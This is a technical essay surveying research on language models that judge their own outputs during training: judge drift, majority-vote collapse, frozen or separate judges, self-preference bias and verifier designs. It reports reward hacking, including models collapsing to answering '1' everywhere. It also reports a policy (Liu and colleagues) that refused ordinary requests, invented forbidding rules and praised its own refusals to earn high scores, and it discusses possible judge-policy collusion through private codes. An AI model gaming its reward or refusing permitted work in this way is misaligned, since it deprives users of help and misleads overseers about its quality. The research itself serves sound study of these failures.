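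Using the outside scorers for every image gave worse results than using them for one in 16, even though the scores they gave rose far more. This suggests that the policy can also exploit the outside scorers if it trains on them heavily enough. A penalty for moving away from the original model, of the kind used in RLHF, did not work as a substitute for the outside scorers. In 35 runs at seven penalty strengths, every strength low enough to allow the required learning also let the outside scores fall too far.

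These results come from two image generators and one phrasing of the judge's question, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models. But the mechanism that changed the judge doesn't depend on images. It only requires that training the policy changes weights the judge also uses.

### When the most common answer counts as correct

Chen and Pan's judge at least had a question of its own to answer. Majority-vote training has no separate judge at all, because the policy's own answers define what counts as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Each training step works as follows:

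1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. The procedure extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label for that problem.
3. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes the rewarded solutions more probable.

The next step takes new labels from the updated model. This can work because the most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer. When the model's mistakes are scattered and it often reaches the right answer, training on the majority answer makes the right answer more frequent.

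Training worked well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition questions. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. When trained on two of the three sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving accuracy gradually. The self-assigned reward jumped as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and a boxed final answer of 1. Since all 32 solutions agreed, they all earned the full reward.

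Splitting a change in the self-score into the part caused by changed outputs and the part caused by a changed label separates the useful phase from the collapse. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, but 14 of the model's 32 solutions give 12 and only 10 give 15. The label is the most common answer, 12, and the average reward is 14/32, or 0.44. If training raises the number of solutions that give 12 to 24, the reward rises to 0.75. The label is still 12, so the whole rise comes from changed outputs. This is exploitation, because the model has become more consistent about a wrong answer. If the label had been right, the same process would have been real improvement.

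Now suppose the model answers 1 every time. The label becomes 1 and the reward becomes 1.00, but under the old label the reward would be 0. The changed outputs contribute −0.44 to the change in reward and the changed evaluator contributes +1.00, so the reward rises only because the label changed along with the answers.

As a remedy, Shafayat and colleagues tried training on fixed labels, which the original model produced by voting on every problem once. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy, even though the labels came from the same voting rule and contained the original model's mistakes. Updating the labels during training had therefore added risk but little benefit. Stopping early also preserved most of the gains, but choosing when to stop required some problems with known answers.

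### Why every problem gets the same answer

The model could earn the full reward by answering each problem consistently, even if its answers differed between problems, so the reward alone doesn't explain why it settled on 1 for everything. The number of training problems also matters. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied majority voting and several rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy first rose and then collapsed under every reward, but training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong. They did not study written self-judgments like those Yuan and colleagues used.

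Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites their thresholds, with stable training on up to 128 problems and reward hacking at 512 or more, and offers an explanation. Ding's model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. A number $z_i$ determines how strongly the policy favors one answer to problem $i$, and it has two components:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The component $u_i$ is specific to that problem. The component $v$ is shared by all of them, such as a general bias toward the number 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of $v$'s influence. Training pushes the model's answer to each problem toward the current majority answer. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the updates, while $v$ receives updates from every problem.

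At first, different problems push $v$ in different directions and their effects cancel. But if chance tips $v$ slightly one way, problems on which the model is undecided start to lean that way too, and their votes then push $v$ further. The push fades once the model has made up its mind about each problem. With few problems, this happens before $v$ has moved far. With many, each problem settles more slowly, and $v$ has time to overturn the individual preferences. The critical number of problems is approximately

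$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance tilt and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. Suppose that the model gives its preferred answer 62 percent of the time and draws three answers per problem, which makes $G$ about 0.51. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, collapse sets in above roughly 450 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the threshold to about 110.

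Ding tested the idea by training a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, on its own majority votes. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. A bonus for spreading answers evenly across each batch stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but another shared pattern then took over and accuracy still suffered. Calculations made before training did not reliably predict which runs would collapse, so the formula is better as an explanation than as a safety limit.

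### When exploration prevents collapse

Another way to prevent collapse is to reward the policy for varying its answers, which reinforcement learning researchers call exploration. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) worked out how strong this incentive needs to be. Their theory covers a single problem with $n$ possible answers. An answer's reward is the probability that another attempt gives the same answer, and a term with strength $c$ pulls the policy toward giving all answers equally often.

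If $c$ is below $1/n$, the policy almost always converges to whichever answer was most common at the start. If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, it always ends up giving every answer equally often. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the starting point. With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28.

Suppose that one answer starts with a share $M$ below one half and the others are equally common. Preventing commitment then takes a strength above

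$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten answers, this is 0.18 when the leading answer has 20 percent of the probability and 0.27 when it has 40 percent. Exploration is therefore most effective early, before the policy has a strong favorite.

A policy that gives all ten answers equally often is useless, so Hwang and Hwang also analyzed a bonus for rare answers. If $N_a$ of the $G$ attempts in a group give answer $a$, each of them receives a bonus of $-c_b\log(N_a/G)$. Near collapse, a typical group has $G-1$ attempts that agree and one that differs. The majority earns 1 plus a tiny bonus, and the odd one out earns only its bonus, so the odd one out does better when

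$$c_b \log G > 1 + c_b \log\frac{G}{G-1}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.51. The size of the bonus needed also depends on when it is added. GRPO, a common training algorithm, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With one dissenter in eight, this roughly triples the majority's advantage. A bonus added after the division isn't scaled up, so it has to be about three times as large to reverse a collapse.

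Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model's answers had collapsed onto a single one for 66 to 79 percent of the tracked problems after 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 reduced this to at most 2 percent when added before the division, but had almost no effect when added after it.

The bonus prevented collapse, but it left single answers less accurate than training without it. The model was right on 36.5 percent of individual attempts with the bonus, compared with 48.1 percent without it and 35.4 percent before training. The bonus helped when the model had 32 attempts at each problem. At least one attempt was right on 71.0 percent of problems with the bonus and 56.1 percent without. Making use of that variety requires a way to pick out the right answer. When a separate verifier model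 chose among new sets of 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9 percent with the bonus and 52.6 percent without, but the untrained model did better than either, at 60.3 percent.

Hwang and Hwang also proved that, in their model of a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes which answer is ahead. This exploration can stop a wrong majority from driving out the right answer, but correcting the majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

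### Drift without a tamperer

Chen and Pan's training did not reward any change in the judge, but the judge deteriorated. It shared weights with the generator, so it changed as the generator learned to produce higher-scoring images. This was ordinary learning, but so were the rounds in which Yuan and colleagues' judge improved slightly, so we can't use that label to decide whether the result was acceptable.

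"Corruption" describes the result, whatever caused it. A judge that ranks 63 percent of pairs correctly instead of 81 percent is corrupted even if nothing tampered with it. Similarly, vibrations from a workshop's machines can slowly put a scale out of adjustment without anyone tampering with it. The sensible response is to move the scale away from the vibrations, much as Chen and Pan protected the judge by locking it.

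Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering doesn't require intent, so this could still count if the designers had required the judge to keep ranking the 300 test pairs about as well as before.

A narrower use of "tampering" is more helpful here, because the remedy depends on the cause. If drift is a by-product of training, separating the policy's weights from the judge's removes it. If the policy has an incentive to soften its judge, it might still try to do so after the weights are separated, for example by adding persuasive text to its answers. "Corruption by drift" is therefore the better name for Chen and Pan's result.

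Majority voting is closer to the boundary of reward tampering. Each answer is also a vote on the label that will score it, so it can affect its own reward within a single step. If two answers disagree, a third earns the reward by matching either one. The designers chose this rule and expected answers to influence the labels, but they also relied on agreement to indicate correctness, which it no longer does when the policy answers 1 to everything.

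Africa and Ting's practical test suggests that this case is tampering, because the fix was to take control of the measurement away from the policy. Shafayat and colleagues kept the voting rule but took the votes from a model that training couldn't change. However, the policy was only maximizing the reward as written, and always giving the same answer is one of the best ways to do that. The collapse is certainly reward hacking. It is also tampering if the designers treated the vote as a measurement of correctness, but not if they treated it as the goal.

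### Telling a better judge from a laxer one

A judge can give higher scores because it has learned to recognize good answers it used to reject, or because it accepts almost anything. The average score doesn't distinguish between these. Suppose that three judges read the same 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
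| Original | 80 | 40 | 60% |
| Laxer | 95 | 65 | 80% |
| Better | 95 | 25 | 60% |

The better judge has the same pass rate as the original, so a team that tracked only that rate would miss the improvement. The team could detect it by counting how many right and wrong answers each judge accepts, but this requires answers that someone has graded independently.

A ranking test like Chen and Pan's has the opposite weakness, because it misses uniform leniency. This leniency does little harm when training only compares answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, but it lets more bad answers through when training accepts every answer above a fixed threshold. A useful check therefore measures both how well the judge ranks answers and how far its scores are, on average, from the independent scores.

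Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, developed a way to monitor the gap between a judge's scores and human scores in commercial products that use a language model as a judge. Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items. The current judge then rescores these items at regular intervals, mixed in with its normal work. Since the items and human scores never change, only a change in the judge can alter the gap. Li tests separately for whether the judge has become more lenient and whether it has become harsher.

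Li tried this on a real change of judge, from one version of Google's Gemini to another. The new version gave higher scores on eight of nine criteria across two datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. When one of 200 human-scored items was rescored after every fifth new item, the method detected the change in all 60 trials on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. With 50 human-scored items and one rescored after every twentieth new item, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 trials on each. A common alternative repeats an ordinary statistical test after each new score. On the first dataset, it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the trials in which nothing had changed.

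Li's alarm means that the judge has moved from its starting point, possibly closer to the human scores. A judge that began too harsh and became more lenient would set off the alarm while improving. Comparing the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores before and after the move shows whether the judge improved on average. This comparison can still hide changes in individual verdicts. The old and new Gemini judges gave identical scores to between 63 and 84 percent of items, depending on the criterion, although the averages had barely moved.

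When a model trains on its own scores, the human-scored items must stay out of training, because the policy and judge could otherwise learn those particular answers. The set also needs regular additions from the policy's latest output, since Chen and Pan's frozen judge stayed perfectly stable on old images while becoming unreliable on new ones. Li notes that if people's standards change, a growing gap between human and judge scores no longer shows that the judge is at fault, and the items need fresh human scores.

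## What a frozen judge or a separate copy restores

When Chen and Pan locked their judge's weights, the judge stopped changing but became poor at ranking the policy's new images. A separate judge can therefore make tampering much easier to define without making training much safer. Developers can separate the judge from the policy by using older weights, by giving the judge a fresh conversation, or by taking it from another model family. They can also combine these arrangements, which block different kinds of influence:

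| Judge | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, frozen | Training the policy can't change the judge | Answers that exploit the judge's existing errors |
| Slow average of past weights | An answer can't change the judge that is about to score it | The same, plus gradual drift as the average follows the policy |
| Current weights, fresh conversation | The judge doesn't see the policy's earlier remarks and drafts | The same errors, plus drift through the shared weights |
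| Another model family, frozen | Training can't change the judge, and the two share fewer blind spots | Errors that many models make, and persuasive text in the answer |

### What freezing does for the definition

If developers save a model's weights as $\theta_0$ and use them for all the judging, the score $R(x,y;\theta_0)$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, apart from any randomness in how the judge writes its verdict. The judge is now part of the environment by Sutton and Barto's rule, because the agent can't change it at will, even though agent and judge started as the same network.

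Freezing the judge removes the case that least fits the definition of reward tampering, in which training on answers makes the judge more lenient. If the score rises under a frozen judge, the answers must have changed. They may be better, they may exploit the judge's errors, or they may contain false information that counts as input tampering. An agent with access to the training computer could still overwrite the judge's saved weights, but that would be tampering in the ordinary sense, and comparing the file with a backup would reveal it.

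A frozen copy is also useful when developers want the judge to keep changing, because they can measure the change against it. They should compare each new judge with the original as well as with the previous version. Suppose they allow the average score on a fixed set of answers to move by 0.05, and each round of training raises it by 0.02. No judge would differ from the previous one by more than the limit, even though the total rise would reach 0.40 after 20 rounds. Comparing each judge with the original would show the limit exceeded in the third round, when the total rise reaches 0.06.

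The original judge may still be wrong, but comparing scores against it can help reveal tampering. Similarly, an exam's printed mark scheme makes it easy to see whether someone has altered the marks, even if the scheme contains a mistake.

### A frozen copy in chemistry

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, used a frozen copy to train chemistry models without an answer key. The policy might receive a molecule and write a description of it. The copy then reads the description, and the procedure calculates how probable the copy finds the original molecule:

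$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original molecule, written as $L$ tokens, $y$ is the policy's description, and $\phi$ is the frozen weights. The reward is about −0.11 if the copy gives each token of the molecule a probability of 0.9, and about −0.69 if it gives each token 0.5. A vague description that fits many molecules therefore gets a low reward.

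Kong and colleagues froze the copy because reinforcement learning can become unstable when the reward changes during training. Freezing it also served as an experimental control, since no improvement could come from a change in the judge. The method worked reasonably well, and the share of chemical reactions whose products one model predicted exactly rose from 55.9 to 60.1 percent.

Freezing the judge should also prevent a kind of collusion. If both copies were trained to make round trips succeed, training could produce a private code in which the policy wrote "acid" for every alcohol and the judge read "acid" as alcohol. A frozen judge can't learn a new code. But if the original model already confused the two terms both when describing molecules and when reconstructing them, a wrong description could still lead back to the right molecule.

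The frozen judge allowed one simple shortcut. In retrosynthesis, the model receives a molecule and has to name the ingredients that could produce it. The question and answer use the same notation, so the model can repeat the question as its answer, and the judge can then easily recover the question from it. Kong and colleagues blocked this without changing the judge. They added chemistry software, which depends on neither model's weights, to reject answers in the wrong form. With this check, the model gave exactly the right ingredients 32.3 percent of the time. Without it, the model did so 15.7 percent of the time, about half as often as before reinforcement learning.

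### A teacher that changes slowly

Shafayat and colleagues had prevented majority-vote training from collapsing by taking all the votes from the original model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise in which the source of the votes changes, but more slowly than the policy. Each training step goes as follows:

1. A teacher model writes eight answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label.
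2. The policy writes eight answers of its own and earns 1 for each that matches the label.
3. A reinforcement learning update changes the policy.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the policy's weights.

The last step is a running average:

$$\tilde\theta_k = \alpha\,\tilde\theta_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_k$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ are the teacher's weights after step $k$, $\theta_k$ are the policy's, and $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. If the policy's weights jumped to a new value and stayed there, the teacher would cover half the distance in 69 steps at the first setting and in about 6,900 at the second. So the teacher follows the policy fairly closely at first and later hardly moves.

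Under ordinary majority voting, a policy that answers 1 to everything earns the full reward immediately. With a slow teacher, that policy would lose reward until the teacher also switched to answering 1, and until then training would push the policy away from that answer.

Zhang and colleagues saw the collapse in their own runs with ordinary voting, where label accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. In one example, the model correctly worked out the answer, 142, but gave 0 as its final answer. With the slow teacher, the labels became steadily more accurate and training stayed stable on every problem set.

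Another version of the method uses two wordings of each question instead of separate weights. A second model rewords the question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. Training was stable on one set of problems but collapsed on DAPO, where Shafayat and colleagues' training had also failed. The current policy was still supplying the labels, and a policy that answers 0 to everything will give the same answer to both wordings.

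Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the DAPO problems with several sources of labels, then tested it on four mathematics benchmarks, which range from school problems to competition problems:

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.8% | 72.4% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Current policy's votes | 91.7% | 78.6% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Frozen teacher's votes | 88.4% | 78.0% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
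| Slow teacher's votes | 94.0% | 80.6% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| True answers | 87.2% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The scores in the second row probably come from before the collapse. GSM8K scores rose sharply after any kind of training, which suggests that the untrained model often failed to present its answers properly, so not all of the improvement is better arithmetic. Training with the slow teacher beat training with the true answers on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is easy enough for self-training to bring out abilities the model already had. On the three harder benchmarks, the true answers worked clearly better.

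A slow average delays the policy's influence on the judge but doesn't remove it. Chen and Pan's image generator also had a judge that was a running average of the policy, and this prevented less than half of the extra damage from shared weights. Averaging also doesn't help when the teacher is wrong from the start, because training makes the policy more consistent about the wrong answer and the teacher gradually follows.

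### Whether a frozen judge limits improvement

The main argument against freezing the judge comes from Yuan and colleagues, who thought a frozen reward model would limit what the policy can learn. They hoped that if one model both responded and judged, skills from each task would carry over to the other, and that each improved judge would produce better training data for the next. They expected these gains to level off eventually.

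Their own results give this argument modest support. M2, whose judgments produced M3's training data, agreed with human rankings 1.7 percentage points more often than M1. If the same difference held for the 6,942 training pairs, replacing M1 with M2 as the judge would have corrected about 120 of them. M3 was a slightly better judge than M2, but no later model was trained on its judgments. Other measures of judging stopped improving. When M1 gave an answer full marks, people had also ranked it highest 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.3 percent for M2 and 43.2 percent for M3. Because the policy and judge changed together, the results also can't show how well M3 would have done if M1 had remained the judge.

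Zhang and colleagues' comparison is more direct because they changed only whether the teacher was updated during training. The updated teacher gave better results on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Its labels also became more accurate during training, while the frozen teacher's accuracy stayed about the same. Freezing the teacher therefore limited what the policy learned, but the policy still learned most of what it could have learned from the updated teacher. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels barely reduced performance.

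A policy can also surpass the frozen judge that scores it. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one (the generation-verification gap), and a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so the policy can learn to do reliably what its judge does only some of the time.

Developers can avoid much of the drawback of freezing the judge by replacing it at intervals. In another version of Kong and colleagues' method, the model first learns to predict the ingredients of a reaction from its product, with a frozen copy of itself as judge. A new copy of the improved model then judges while the model learns to predict products from ingredients. The model kept improving at both tasks over four rounds, but it improved less consistently when it had to generate its own training examples.

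The judge stays fixed within each round, and developers can test its replacement on independently graded answers before using it. Yuan and colleagues give a good reason to replace the judge from time to time, but their argument doesn't require changing it whenever the policy changes.

### The same model in a fresh conversation

Separating the judge's context can help even when the weights never change. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge to improve 23 college application essays. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, then the author rewrote it, and this cycle ran five times. Both roles could see earlier parts of the exchange. No training took place, so a change in weights couldn't have made the judge more lenient.

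The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the last drafts were getting worse. When the same model scored each draft in a fresh conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. Like the model in the fresh conversations, the human readers saw one draft at a time and knew nothing about the exchange that had produced it.

Pan and colleagues varied how much of the history each role could see. The gap between the judge and the human readers was clear when both roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, although 23 essays per condition is too few to rule out a modest effect. Pan and colleagues think that a shared history makes both roles misread the rubric in the same way. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and both models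 are now very old.

The fresh judge had an easier task than a judge used for training, because its scores never guided the rewriting. The essays had adapted to the other judge's comments. Zhou's self-judging model always scored answers in a fresh prompt, but training produced wrong answers that it accepted anyway. A judge in a fresh conversation still reads the answer, which may itself contain persuasion.

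### A judge from another family

Liu and colleagues' most successful policy learned to fool its judge even though the two were separated in three ways. The policy was a Llama model and the judge a Qwen model, the judge stayed frozen, and it read each answer in a fresh prompt.

The experiment used judges of several sizes, trained beforehand to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model that served as the standard. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Every policy trained against a judge that scored immediately ended up with nearly perfect scores from that judge, while its scores from the standard fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

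With judges that reasoned first, the standard's scores rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. This seemed to solve the problem until Liu and colleagues read 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it avoided the tasks in the same way every time. It refused ordinary requests, invented rules that forbade them, and added a favorable assessment of its refusal. They rewrote the standard's instructions to warn against this pattern, but the standard still gave the outputs high scores.

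The added assessment is another form of self-grading. The training procedure didn't use it as the reward, but it helped raise the reward the judge gave. Using a judge from another model family doesn't prevent this if the judge still reads everything the policy writes.

A judge's agreement with the standard on ordinary answers didn't predict how well policies trained against it would do by that standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used detailed rubrics but didn't reason scored 0.90, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 0.89. Policies trained against the first did badly by the standard, while policies trained against the second learned to satisfy it, though this didn't mean their answers were good. Developers who choose a separate judge by testing it on existing answers therefore learn little about how well it will judge answers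 written to get high scores from it.

Using a judge from another model family can still reduce shared errors. In Zhou's experiment, training led judges to accept more wrong answers, but the increase was smaller for judges from other families than for those from the policy's own family.

### Leniency toward one's own text

A separate copy might also score the policy leniently because the two write alike. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare news summaries and found that each tended to prefer its own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, each model's preference for its own rose in proportion to how well it could recognize them.

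The study didn't measure which summaries were better, so some of the models' preference for their own summaries could have been deserved. The indirect evidence of bias was that both models in a pair often favored their own summaries. If one model gives its own summaries a 70 percent chance of being better and its rival gives its own 50 percent, the figures add up to 120 percent, so at least one must be too high. But two judges with different tastes could produce the same figures if each had written the kind of summary it rates highly.

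Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed a better comparison. A model that can't solve a problem may have to guess when it judges answers to that problem. If it votes for its own wrong answer half the time, this looks like favoritism, but it might vote for anybody's wrong answer half the time. So they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

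$$\text{excess} = P(\text{votes for its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{votes for another's inferior answer})$$

On 58 multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answers a 65.4 percent chance of being better than a correct one. It gave other models' wrong answers about a 42 percent chance, so only about 23 percentage points of the apparent favoritism depended on who had written the answer.

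Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. None remained when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for their own poor summaries than for other models' poor summaries. Some of the larger models still favored themselves. The correction is less certain for summaries and other open-ended tasks, because language models also decided which answers were inferior.

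Later studies disagree about how much favoritism remains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges and found that the favoritism came from differences in quality and from two judges that were bad at telling good work from poor. Kimi K2.6 appeared to favor itself the most, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a more persistent effect in medical answers. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, and seven still did so without a rubric. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8 percent, so hiding the names offers little protection. But the outside judges could have been mistaken about some answers, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't necessarily biased.

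The medical judges also favored answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. A separately trained sibling may therefore be no more neutral than an exact copy. Another developer's model might not be neutral either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favor models that behave like them. It also cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A judge might therefore prefer familiar text without recognizing its source.

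Self-preference may do less harm in self-rewarding training than in comparisons between different models, because the judge usually compares answers that all come from the same policy. It still matters if the judge gives the most familiar answers a larger bonus, because training would then favor the model's most typical writing over its best.

### Bias, shared taste and tampering

Whether a copy's leniency counts as tampering depends on why it is lenient. Suppose a woman judges a baking contest that her sister has entered. If she prefers her sister's cake because they both learned to bake with plenty of lemon, they share a taste, and she would like a stranger's lemon cake just as much. If she gives extra points because she recognizes her sister's cake tin, she is biased. Her sister would be tampering if she hid a note in the cake asking for first prize.

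Roytburg and colleagues' method helps separate the first two cases in models by testing whether a judge would treat similar work by another author the same way. It can't separate them completely, because the other author's wrong answer may differ in style.

Neither a shared taste nor a bias is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition. A frozen copy had its preferences before the policy's training began, so the policy didn't cause them. If training then leads the policy to exaggerate a style the copy overrates, this is exploitation. It becomes input tampering if the designers required anonymous judging and the policy identifies itself to the copy.

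Panickssery and colleagues worry about a stronger form of this, in which two copies of one model effectively cooperate. The policy could ignore the judge's comments and pursue an interpretation of the task that both copies share but their designers didn't intend. Freezing the judge would keep training from making its interpretation worse, but wouldn't correct it. A fresh conversation wouldn't remove the interpretation either, because it would still be in both copies' weights.

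## Training the judging role on a separate signal

Freezing the judge preserves its initial errors, but letting it change with the policy can introduce new ones. A third remedy is to keep training the judge, but on evidence that the policy can't control. The judge can even share weights with the policy.

Suppose a translator also checks her own translations, and her agency pays her for every page she approves. If her standards change because examiners grade her checking on texts with known errors, nobody should object, even if she then approves more of her own pages. But it is a problem if paying her for approvals lowers her standards, even if nobody can point to a dishonest decision.

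The same distinction gives a criterion for models that judge themselves. Influence on the judge is legitimate when it comes through the judge's own training signal, and suspect when it comes from pressure to score the policy's outputs higher. With shared weights $\theta$, a single update can contain both:

$$\Delta\theta = \underbrace{\eta_1\,R(x,y;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{learning to answer}} + \underbrace{\eta_2\,A(v,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v\mid x',y')}_{\text{learning to judge}}$$

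The first part is the earlier update rule, where $R$ is the judge's score for the answer $y$. In the second part, $v$ is the model's verdict on an answer $y'$ to a prompt $x'$, and $z$ is outside evidence about that answer, such as an expert's mark. $A$ is higher when the verdict agrees with the evidence. $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes.

The policy often writes the answers $y'$ that the judge practices on, which is acceptable as long as the policy can't affect $z$. Because the two roles share weights, learning to answer also changes the judge, and that part of the update doesn't reward accurate judging. This change may be harmless or even useful, but it is suspect until someone tests the judge on independently graded answers. An engineer can also check the training code for two clear violations: rewarding the judging role for giving high scores, and keeping whichever version of the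 judge scores the policy highest.

A separate signal corrects the judge after the answering role has shifted it, but doesn't prevent the shift. The signal therefore has to be strong enough and has to cover the kinds of answers on which the judge drifts. Calibration rewards, which check a model's grade against an answer key, are the simplest version. Chen and Pan instead locked their judge and sent a few images to outside scorers, whose scores trained only the policy.

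### A verifier, a second verifier and a prover

DeepSeekMath-V2 earns part of its reward by predicting how a verifier will score its proofs. The verifier has a training signal of its own, which Shao and colleagues built up in steps:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
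2. They trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and then score it. Its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the mathematician's.
3. Mathematicians scored some of the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a second-level verifier on those scores. It checks whether the flaws in an analysis really exist and whether they justify the score.
4. They trained the first verifier further, multiplying its reward by the second-level verifier's score for its analysis.
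5. The prover started from the verifier's weights and learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly.
6. The team then trained one checkpoint to do both jobs, and the next round's verifier started from it.

The second-level verifier makes it possible to penalize a correct score that is justified by an invented flaw. Suppose a mathematician gave a proof 0.5, and the verifier also gave it 0.5 but cited a flaw that doesn't exist. The verifier would earn the full reward in step 2, but nothing in step 4 if the second-level verifier gives its analysis 0. After this change, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second-level verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because those ratings also determined the reward, part of the rise could be exploitation.

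The early rounds clearly meet the criterion. The prover's proofs could become training examples for the verifier, but mathematicians graded them, and the verifier received no extra reward for scoring them too high.

In the last two rounds, an automated procedure replaced the mathematicians. The verifier analyzed each new proof several times, and the second-level verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. If the second-level verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no reported flaw, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases. In quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

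Repeating the analysis makes this more reliable than a single verdict. If each analysis has a 10 percent chance of spotting a subtle flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the model has a misconception that hides the flaw, every analysis will miss it. The proof then gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept such flaws. The evidence in these rounds was less independent than the mathematicians' marks because it came from a model that shared much of its training with the prover. It was still reasonably safe from inflation, because the procedure didn't reward high labels and took the lowest score that survived checking.

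Mathematicians also graded the final model's best competition proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It used the same weights to write and check these proofs, in a search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its work.

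### Learning to judge on tasks that a program can check

A proof has a standard of correctness that experts can apply, but much of what people ask of a language model has no such standard. Moonshot's approach with Kimi K2 was to train the model's judgment where a program can check answers and then use that judgment where no program can. The company's Kimi website describes K2 as acting as its own critic on such tasks. The training works as follows:

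1. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on collections of preferences so that it starts as a competent judge.
2. K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt.
3. In the role of critic, K2 compares the responses two at a time against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking provides the reward.
4. K2 also attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Moonshot uses these attempts and their results to keep updating the critic.

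The program's results are the separate signal, and they correct the critic if it prefers a neat wrong solution to a messy right one. K2 generates the attempts but does not determine which are right.

The generating role affects which examples the critic sees. If 95 of every 100 attempts are right, a critic that approves everything is right 95 percent of the time, so a reward for accuracy barely discourages leniency. Developers can avoid this by training the critic on pairs with one right and one wrong attempt, since it can't prefer both.

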